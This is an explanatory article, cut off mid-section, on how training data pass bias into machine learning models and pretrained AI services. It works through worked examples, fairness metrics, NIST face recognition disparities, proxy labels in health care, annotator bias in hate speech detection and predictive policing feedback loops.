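# How training data determines bias in machine learning models, and why pretrained services pass it on to their customers

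## What does "bias in, bias out" mean, and what is a pretrained service?

"Bias in, bias out" is a saying about machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The saying means that a program trained on examples that reflect unfairness between groups of people will also treat those groups unfairly. How far this is true matters because employers use such programs to sort job applicants, banks use them to score borrowers, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. It also matters to the many organisations that rent an already trained program from a large technology company over the internet and have never seen the examples it learned from.

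### Fitting a model

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters using training data, which is a collection of examples. Each example contains inputs (the facts the model is given) and usually a label (the answer it should give). A loss function measures how far the model's answer is from the label on one example. Fitting the model means searching for the parameter values that minimize the average loss over all the examples.

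For example, an employer could train a model on records of 100 past applicants. The only input is whether an applicant's degree came from a women's college, and the label is 1 if the employer hired the applicant and 0 if not. The employer hired 40 of the 80 applicants from other colleges and 2 of the 20 from women's colleges. The model must give each applicant a score p between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference (p − label)². If everyone must get the same score, the best choice is 0.42, the overall hiring rate, and the average loss is about 0.244. If the model can use the college, the best scores are 0.5 for applicants from other colleges and 0.1 for those from women's colleges, and the average loss falls to 0.218. Fitting therefore ends at these scores. The model marks down women's colleges, without anyone telling it to, because reproducing the difference in the records lowers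 the average loss.

Suppose also that the two sets of applicants were equally good at the job. The scores would not change, because the records contain hiring decisions and nothing about ability. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) presented a nearly identical case to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If an employer consistently rejected graduates of women's or historically black colleges, a computer trained on those decisions may learn to reject them too, since it cannot detect that the decisions were wrong. A full-size model may have billions of parameters, which the software sets through many small adjustments, but it is still lowering an average of this kind. Any pattern in the examples that helps to lower that average is liable to end up in the model.

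### From garbage to bias

The idea behind the saying is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the 19th century, recalled that people had twice asked him whether putting in the wrong figures would still produce the right answers. He could not understand the confusion of ideas behind the question, as Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* recounts.

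The earliest printed use of the phrase in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from the Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. In that article, the garbage was mostly bad programming. William Mellin, a US Army computer specialist, explained that if the programmer made mistakes, so would the machine, because it could not think for itself. By 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase about the information that naval staff fed into a computer, which is how it is still used. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, later believed he had coined it in 1958 or 1959, but the 1957 article is earlier, and nobody knows who was first. In December 1961 a reader complained to the Los Angeles Times that data processing people had coined the term "to defend their position", and that a proper system should include controls to secure the right results. People who object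 to "bias in, bias out" now make a similar argument.

The idea reached discrimination law through work such as *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016). In testimony that previewed the article, Barocas and Selbst told the commission that an algorithm is "only as good as the data upon which it has been ...". They described two ways the data can go wrong. Prejudice may have shaped the past judgements that serve as labels, as in the college example. Or the records may include too few members of some group, perhaps because the employer seldom hired them, so the model barely captures what distinguishes a good worker in that group.

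The phrase is the title of a 2019 law review article by Mayson, who credited the title to Maron Deering. *Bias In, Bias Out* adapted the computing idiom to the tools that American courts and police use to estimate the risk of future crime. Mayson argued that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If police arrested black people more often than white people in the years the data cover, an accurate model will predict more arrests of black people, and removing inputs that correlate with race cannot prevent this without making the predictions worse. Some of the gap may be distortion, where arrests reflect police habits more than the conduct of the people arrested, and some may reflect real differences that an unequal society has produced. Better records would help only with the distortion.

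*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls the saying "folk wisdom" and shows in theory that it can fail outright. Its example is police searches, where the data show whether a pedestrian carried contraband only if an officer chose to search. Officers decide whom to search partly on unrecorded things, such as how a person behaves. An officer who is biased against black pedestrians searches them on weaker suspicion, so more of those searches turn up nothing. A model trained on completed searches to predict contraband will then rate black pedestrians as lower risk than it would have with an unbiased officer's data. The more biased the officer, the more the model favours black pedestrians. A model trained to predict whom the officer will search, by contrast, does inherit the bias. The result rests on assumptions, among them that officers do not plant or ignore evidence, and it doesn't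 apply to the employer above, whose labels were the biased decisions themselves. To tell how prejudice in the data will affect a model, one has to know what the labels record and how the examples got into the dataset.

Abeba Birhane raises a broader objection in an entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The slogan presents data as the only source of bias, when developers can introduce it at any stage from framing the problem to deploying the system. Civil rights advocates have tended to avoid that mistake. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a chapter by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, lists biased training data first among the causes but also cites how people design and deploy the systems.

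### What "bias" refers to

"Bias" covers several different faults. A model may make more errors about one group than another, as when face recognition software misidentifies black people more often than white people. It may produce unequal outcomes. Birhane lists the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that penalised women. Or it may portray people unfairly. Birhane cites research in which language models, the systems that generate text, made racist associations with African Americans based on dialect alone. These faults can occur separately. A translation program can turn every doctor into a man without denying anyone a job, and a lender can have equal error rates for two groups while approving far more loans in one of them.

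Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. This need not involve groups of people; a scale that always reads a kilogram too heavy is biased. Barocas and Selbst use this sense in the term "sampling bias", which describes a sample that represents parts of a population out of proportion. One kind of bias can occur without the other. If the employer's 100 records were a complete and accurate account of everyone who ever applied, they would have no sampling bias. The figure of 0.1 would be a correct estimate of how often that employer hired from women's colleges, but a model that used it to choose staff would still discriminate.

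### Two ways to measure it

Simple formulas can measure both unequal errors and unequal decisions. Suppose an insurer's system flags claims as suspected fraud, and investigators later establish which claims were fraudulent. The figures here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest, not flagged | 855 | 153 |
| Honest, flagged | 45 | 27 |
| Fraudulent, flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 20 | 4 |
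| All claims | 1,000 | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases (here, honest claims) that the system wrongly marks positive:

False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

The false positive rate is 45 ÷ 900, or 5%, for group A and 27 ÷ 180, or 15%, for group B. The difference between the two rates, 10 percentage points, is the false positive rate gap. An honest person in group B is three times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest person in group A.

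The demographic parity difference leaves the truth of each case aside and compares how often each group gets a positive result:

Demographic parity difference = | share of group A marked positive − share of group B marked positive |

The system flags 125 of 1,000 claims in group A (12.5%) and 43 of 200 in group B (21.5%). In this example, fraud is equally common in both groups and the system catches 80% of it in each, so the entire 9-percentage-point difference comes from flagging honest people in group B more often than honest people in group A.

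The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses Ŷ for the system's decision, Y for the truth and A for the group. Demographic parity holds when Ŷ is statistically independent of A. Equalized odds, a stricter condition on errors, holds when Ŷ is independent of A once Y is known. This requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates (the share of real fraud that the system catches). The insurer's system fails equalized odds because its true positive rates are equal but its false positive rates are not. A system that never made an error would have no false positive rate gap, but it would still show a demographic parity difference if fraud were more common in one group.

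The system's overall accuracy of 92% hides the problem because group A supplies five-sixths of the claims. Ferrara warns that overall figures can do this, and also cautions against reading too much into a single number from a small group. Group B has only 180 honest claims, so the 15% is uncertain by about five points in either direction. Neither measure works for stereotyped portrayal, where there may be no decision to count and no correct answer to compare it with.

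### Pretrained models and the services built on them

The employer in the first example had its own records, but many organisations that want software to recognise faces or translate text lack suitable data, computing power and staff. They can start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, such as millions of photographs or a great deal of web text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It starts from the parameter values that pretraining produced, so it needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a general image model on a few thousand skin photographs.

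A company can also keep the model on its own computers and sell the use of it. The company is then the provider of a pretrained service, and an organisation that builds the service into its own product or decisions is the customer. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The customer's software sends a request, such as an image with an instruction to find all the faces in it, through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for messages between programs. The provider checks that the customer has an account and permission, runs the model on the image and returns the result. The customer pays by use, typically per image or per function applied to it. Providers deliberately make the services general, so one customer may use object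 recognition in a warehouse while another uses the same service for video surveillance.

Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Context*, sorted the market into three kinds of service by how much the customer controls.

On an AutoML (automated machine learning) platform, the customer uploads a dataset, picks the quantity to predict and sets a limit on training time, and the platform builds a model. Customers choose the training data, so they could at least check it for bias, but they have little control over the rest. Google's platform provided only the model it ranked best, while Microsoft's also showed the alternatives. When the researchers ran Microsoft's platform on German credit records, the top-ranked model was more biased between the sexes than an available alternative, by up to 12% on the demographic parity difference. Across their tests, they found fairer models that were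 only slightly less accurate.

AI APIs offer ready-made models for images, speech, text and data analysis. The customer decides which function to call, what data to send and how to use the output. The provider has already chosen the training data and trained the model, generally with little or no input from the customer. Some products, such as Amazon's Rekognition Custom Labels, let customers tailor part of the service.

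In a fully managed service, the provider supplies a whole working process, often with several models and its own user interface. HireVue does this for recruitment and Lunit for radiology. The customer needs hardly any technical knowledge and has almost no control over the models. In recruitment, the provider may score and rank the candidates and also choose which definition of fairness the ranking must meet, so that the employer receives only a list of names and scores.

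The problem of unseen training data only partly applies to AutoML platforms, because the customer supplies the examples. APIs and fully managed products are entirely pretrained services, because the provider trains the model before the customer uses it.

Lewicki and colleagues left language models and tools such as ChatGPT out of their scheme, though they noted that some of their points might apply there too. Language models that customers reach through an API closely fit the pattern of the ready-made services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell this kind of access. The customer's software sends text, the model returns a reply, and the provider charges by the amount of text. Customers get some extra control because they can write standing instructions for the model in ordinary language, and providers offer fine-tuning for some models, but the provider still chooses the pretraining data.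 Language models also have a much wider range of uses than a service that finds faces in photographs. The same model may screen job applications for one customer and write children's stories for another.

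## How does having little data on a group raise that group's error rate?

A group that supplies few of the training examples can have a high error rate for two reasons. The model may fit the larger group well and the smaller one poorly, because errors on the smaller group hardly affect the average loss. Or the smaller group may have too few examples for the model to learn its pattern. The right fix depends on the cause, since more examples may do little for a model that is too simple to fit both groups at once.

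### The average favours the larger group

The average loss over a dataset is a weighted sum of the average losses of the groups in it:

L = α_A L_A + α_B L_B

Here α_A is group A's share of the examples and L_A is the average loss on those examples, and α_B and L_B are the same quantities for group B. If A supplies 90% of the data and B 10%, lowering A's loss by one point reduces the total loss as much as lowering B's by nine points.

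Suppose an employer gives applicants a test, and the scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In group A, the applicants who can do the job are those who score above 0.5. In group B, they are those who score above 0.3, perhaps because the test understates their ability. The model is given only the score, so it must pick one threshold for both groups and accept the applicants who score above it.

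At any threshold t between 0.3 and 0.5, the model wrongly accepts the members of A who score between t and 0.5, and wrongly rejects the members of B who score between 0.3 and t. The error rates are therefore 0.5 − t for A and t − 0.3 for B, and the overall error is

0.9(0.5 − t) + 0.1(t − 0.3) = 0.42 − 0.8t

This falls as t rises, until t reaches 0.5. Above that point, errors grow in both groups.

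| Threshold | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error, A 90% and B 10% | Overall error, equal shares |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

The best single threshold is 0.5. It gives 2% error overall, but all of the errors fall on group B. Of every 100 applicants in B, 70 can do the job, and the model turns away 20 of those 70. The best threshold would still be 0.5 with ten million records in the same proportions.

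If the employer balances the data so that each group supplies half, every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 gives 10% error overall. Minimizing the error rate therefore doesn't favor 0.4, where the groups fare equally, over 0.5, where B has all the errors. A loss function whose penalty for a mistake grew with the distance between the score and the group's own correct threshold would break the tie. The best threshold would then be 0.4 with balanced data, compared with 0.48 with the original data. But a threshold of 0.4 still gives 10% error in each group, so in the balanced data it moves errors from B to A without reducing the total. Among real applicants, 90% of whom belong to A, the overall error rises from 2% to 10%. To eliminate the errors, the model needs more information, either group membership or a measurement that explains why a score of 0.4 means different things in A and B.

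### Too few examples to find the pattern

In that example the model knew exactly how scores related to ability in each group. Normally it has to estimate this from examples, and estimates from few examples are poor. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of data:

error of group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

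Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly errors fall as those numbers grow. The constant σ_g sets how much the group's error depends on the number of its own examples, and τ_g sets how much it depends on the size of the whole dataset. The last term, δ_g, is error that no amount of the same kind of data will remove.

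Both counts matter when, for example, pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups but from different starting levels. A model can use everyone's records to estimate the rate, but only a group's own records to estimate its starting level. The error from estimating the starting level therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g.

If the constants are the same for every group, the mix of data that minimizes error across the whole population contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. With p = 1, each group's best share is proportional to the square root of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data. Additional examples from a small group reduce error more because there are so few of them. In the threshold example, by contrast, adding more of group B increased the overall error because the groups needed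 different rules and the model could have only one. The formula doesn't account for that conflict.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to results from five datasets, varying both the groups' shares and the total number of examples. One task was to decide whether the subject of a picture travels by air or by land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Quadrupling the number of animal pictures roughly halved the part of the animals' error that depended on that number, while adding vehicle pictures did almost nothing to reduce the animals' error. When the task was to predict which US adults earned more than $50,000, the error for women depended far more on the total number of records than on the number of women's records. When the researchers kept the total fixed and changed only the shares, overall error in the picture task rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more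 than 80% of the data. Between those shares it barely changed, even though each group's error changed a good deal.

Developers can also give each example from a small group extra weight during training. This helped most when a group was nearly absent, but it helped less than starting with a good mix of data, and it made predictions of book ratings worse. Extra weight adds no new information, and a few heavily weighted examples can shift the model erratically.

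The formula is hard to use for planning. The researchers drew ten pilot samples of book reviews and used each to work out the best mix of genres for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to find out what kind of data a developer should collect. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample. The errors in each group then have three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make. Bias (B), here in the statistician's sense, is the error that arises because the models' typical prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance (V) is the error that arises because individual models differ from the typical one,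 depending on which sample they happened to get. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

| (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

If variance makes up most of the gap, the developer should collect more examples from the group with the higher error. If the gap is in bias, the developer needs a more flexible model, because the current one cannot fit both groups. The whole 20-point gap in the threshold example comes from bias. If the gap is in noise, the available inputs predict the outcome better for one group than for the other. The developer then has to measure something new about people, because more rows of the same data would not help.

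Chen and colleagues tried this on three datasets. When predicting income, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap by 40%, but they estimated that about four points would remain however much data they added. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded facts explained men's pay better. For book ratings, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could close the gap completely.

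The third dataset came from 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, where the model used clinical notes to predict who would die. The model's error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 71%. Black patients died at nearly the same rate as Hispanic patients, but the model's error rate for them was very different. A group's size is evidently a poor guide to its error rate when the groups also differ in how predictable their outcomes are. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it can't detect prejudice in them.

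### Face matching and the single threshold

Face recognition combines both problems, since some groups have few photographs in the training data and the same threshold applies to everyone. The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the software reports that the photographs show the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that training adjusts the software's parameters to raise the score when two photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people. If the data include few Kenyan women, training has few pairs of different Kenyan women whose scores it can lower.

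The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests this software, calls differences in accuracy between groups "demographic differentials". According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a difference in false positives arises when one group's similarity scores are higher or lower than another's, and under-representation in the training data can cause this. Even a small shift in scores can greatly increase false positives. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold lets through 3 in 100,000 of those pairs. If another group's curve sits 0.6 standard deviations higher, about ten times as many of its pairs will pass. A shift of 1.3 standard deviations lets through about a hundred times as many. Operators seldom correct for this, because a system usually can't adjust its threshold to suit the person in the photograph.

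Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured the effect for NIST by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US police, visa, immigration and border records. They tested software that matches one face to another, whereas the better-known Gender Shades study tested software that guesses a person's sex. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which measure how often the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

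In good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. The rate for women was two to five times the rate for men, and rates were also higher for children and old people. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates.

Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, these algorithms should have had the same trouble. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough indication of whose faces were in the training data. However, they did not train any of the algorithms or try to explain the causes of their results, so this evidence is suggestive rather than experimental.

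The differences have persisted despite large gains in accuracy. In 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the worst-off group's false positive rate was between about 6 and over 300 times the geometric mean for all groups, depending on the algorithm. For false negatives, the ratio was almost always between 1 and 2.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides updated in December 2025, gives newer examples. Operators of one algorithm could expect its threshold to produce a false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The measured rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

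The slides also cover searches, in which the software compares one photograph with a whole database. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. Part of that difference arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances of a false match. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women.

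Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the ranking of the best algorithms had changed in NIST's 2026 results but the differences between groups persisted. The Federation of American Scientists reached the same conclusion in its 2026 report, even though error rates in some evaluations have roughly halved every two years.

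### What happens in a large search

A false match rate of 0.00003 sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it may be. A search repeats the comparison for every person in the database. If someone is not in the database, the search gives the right result only if all N comparisons do. Assuming that the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

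If police search for someone who is not in a database of 10,000 people, a false match rate of 0.00003 per comparison gives about a 26% chance of at least one false lead. For a group whose rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 95%. Police databases such as the British one are much larger, which raises the chance further.

A group with few people in the database has fewer chances of a false match, but it can still have the highest false match rate. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which pairs of women falsely match at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and pairs of men at 1 in 10 million. Ignoring matches between the sexes, about 18% of searches for women who are not in the database produce a false match, against 0.8% for men. An operator can raise the threshold until the worst-off group's false match rate is acceptable, but the system will then miss more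 true matches in every group.

NIST warns that some search systems do not follow this formula. Some adjust each score based on the other scores in the database. Others arrange the database into an index or a network of similar faces and skip most of the comparisons. In some of these systems, the rate of false matches stays about the same as the database grows. In the 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for several search algorithms, including products from Idemia and NEC. One of NEC's algorithms was also, on many measures, the most accurate they had evaluated. Results from comparing pairs of photographs therefore can't establish how a search product will behave, and NIST advises testing searches separately.

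### Do balanced datasets equalise errors?

If under-representation causes the differences, equal numbers of photographs should remove them, as some researchers have assumed. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) quotes the view that skewed data are "bound to produce biased models". In its slides, NIST also attributes the differences to training data that lack diversity, but adds that developers do not train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates.

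Experiments only partly support the idea. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) describes networks trained on many mixtures of faces from four racial categories. The mixture clearly affected accuracy for each race, but equal amounts of data did not give equal accuracy. Some mixtures gave higher average accuracy than the equal one, and some gave smaller gaps between the races. In some cases, a network recognised Asian faces better after training on African or white faces than after training on Asian ones.

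A model trained on skewed data can also work well for the smaller group. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) examined a network trained on five or six white people for every African American. It found that the network separated the scores of same-person pairs from those of different-person pairs at least as well for African Americans as for white people.

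That result is compatible with NIST's, because a group's scores can be well separated and still be too high or too low for a shared threshold. Grother and colleagues cite a Florida study of four algorithms that found more false positives and fewer false negatives for African Americans than for white people. One would expect this pattern if all of a group's scores were higher, both for photographs of the same person and for photographs of different people. Such a group could do well with its own threshold and still get too many false matches with the shared one. Researchers who give each group its own threshold, as Grother and colleagues say most academic studies in effect do, will miss the problem.

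In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that predicts when a group's share of the data matters. They fine-tuned copies of models that read chest X-rays, spot skin lesions and detect abusive comments, varying a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning images were of older patients. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when none of its fine-tuning images came from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor a model's poor initial results on that group reliably predicted whether more data would help the group.

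A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. If a model computes similar numbers from older and younger patients' X-rays, examples from one group also help it with the other. In the formula above, σ_g is then close to zero. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only the model's last layer. Their results do not show that a developer could leave a group out from the beginning, because they concern fine-tuning, and the starting models had already trained on a random sample of the same data.

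Balancing a face dataset is also difficult. Training sets often hold millions of photographs gathered from the internet, with no reliable record of who is in them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it isn't clear which groups to balance, since black Americans and East Africans may look different, and nobody knows whether skin tone or face shape accounts for more of the difference in accuracy. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) found a similar problem in test sets that their makers called balanced. These had similar numbers from each group, but the groups' photographs differed in other ways that affect accuracy.

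### Poor photographs

Photographs can cause differences in error rates between groups even if the training data are perfect. A camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or short people at an angle. Both faults make it harder to match two pictures of the same person, so they mainly raise false negatives. In the 2019 tests, black people had the lowest false negative rates in US police photographs, which police take with a standard set-up designed to work for all races. In the hastier photographs taken at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. The police result may partly reflect the number of years between each person's two photographs, an effect Grother and colleagues had not yet analysed.

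The large gaps in false positives, by contrast, appear even in sharp, well-lit portraits, so better cameras would not remove them. Critics say NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it lacks examples of some kinds of bad picture, but replies that high false positive rates do not depend on bad pictures. Poor photographs can widen or narrow the gap in false positives, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers do not yet fully understand this. The question matters for police work, where the picture may be a blurred frame from a security camera. The Federation of American Scientists describes one case in which police arrested Christopher Gatlin after face recognition software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed.

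## How can data that cover every group still teach a model to discriminate?

A model can still discriminate when it is trained on plenty of good records from every group. If the employer in the first example had 10,000 records from women's colleges instead of 20, a model trained on them would still copy the employer's hiring habits.

Developers may train the model to predict the wrong quantity, or the people who label the examples may judge groups by different standards. Earlier decisions may determine which cases enter the data. Text from the web is also full of associations between groups and traits, which a language model picks up as it learns to write.

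### Predicting the wrong quantity

Developers can train a model only on what somebody has measured. If the records lack the quantity they want, they use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it.

Many American hospitals run programmes that give their sickest patients extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial software to help choose the patients. The hospitals want to know who will need the most care, but the software predicts whose care will cost the most, because cost is what insurance claims record. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

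Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these products. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

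At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with equal scores.

However, the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including trouble with transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way some doctors treat Black patients. A model that forecasts spending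 accurately therefore underestimates Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. Adding more Black patients to the training data would improve the forecast of spending but leave this bias unchanged.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. They then looked at who was in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
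|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of these labels. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that gets help.

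The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its national data. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

In a separate exercise, the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%, the study's best-known result. None of the retrained models produced a share close to 46.5%.

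Doctors corrected very little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

A label based on health, such as a count of diagnosed conditions, may also understate need for the same people that the cost label missed, because patients who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

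### Labels that reflect the annotators

A developer may choose the right target and still get wrong answers from the people who label the data. Label bias is systematic labeling error that differs between groups. Software that detects abusive posts is especially prone to it because its labels are opinions, usually those of online workers whom developers pay to mark offensive posts.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech detectors. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. Some words that sound rude to outsiders are harmless in the dialect. "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday", but a commercial moderation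 tool gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

The correlation between African American English and the label "offensive" was 0.42 in the smaller collection, and the dialect's correlation with "abusive" was 0.35 in the larger one. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not marked offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Among tweets not marked abusive, the classifier trained on the larger collection flagged 26% and 4.5%, respectively.

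Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The classifier from the smaller collection agreed with the annotators on 94% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others. Annotators had marked 77% of that collection offensive, and tweets in the dialect were more likely to get that label, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the annotators.

The false positive rates probably also understate the problem, because they were measured against the same annotators' labels. A test that treats biased labels as correct cannot measure how biased they are. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the test counted the classifier as right.

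Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on other tweets. In a set of 56 million, the classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. In another set, where users had reported their own race, the averages were 20% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. Reading these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it.

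Their last experiment doesn't need the assumption, because separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets under different instructions. With no information about dialect, workers gave a definite yes 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30% when they encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race. So the labels depended in good part on what the annotator knew about the speaker. However, some workers may have avoided calling tweets offensive so as not to seem prejudiced, and about 75% of the workers were white, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct.

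### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Some labels are accurate but exist only for people who were selected. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers who study reoffending know the outcome only for released prisoners.

Suppose the employer from the first example replaces its old hiring decisions with job performance ratings as the labels. It has ratings for only 42 of its 100 applicants, 2 from women's colleges and 40 from other colleges. If one of those two did badly, the model's best estimate is that half of all applicants from women's colleges will do badly. An employer that relies on this estimate may stop hiring from those colleges, and it will then never collect the ratings that could correct the estimate.

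The error can also favour the group that faced prejudice, as in Rambachan and Roth's example of police searches. If the employer set a higher bar for applicants from women's colleges, the two it hired may have been exceptional, and their ratings would make the other 18 look better than they are.

### Predictions that shape the next records

The problem can grow when a model's predictions determine which cases people record next, and developers then train the model on those records. For example, some police forces use software to decide where to patrol. Officers find crime where they patrol, and the software uses what they find to decide where to send them next.

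In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

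Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls so far, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a visit to each district turns up a crime. The chance that the next new ball is for district A is

n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

If the records reflected crime alone, this would be λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B). The counts n_A and n_B enter the formula because past records determine where officers go.

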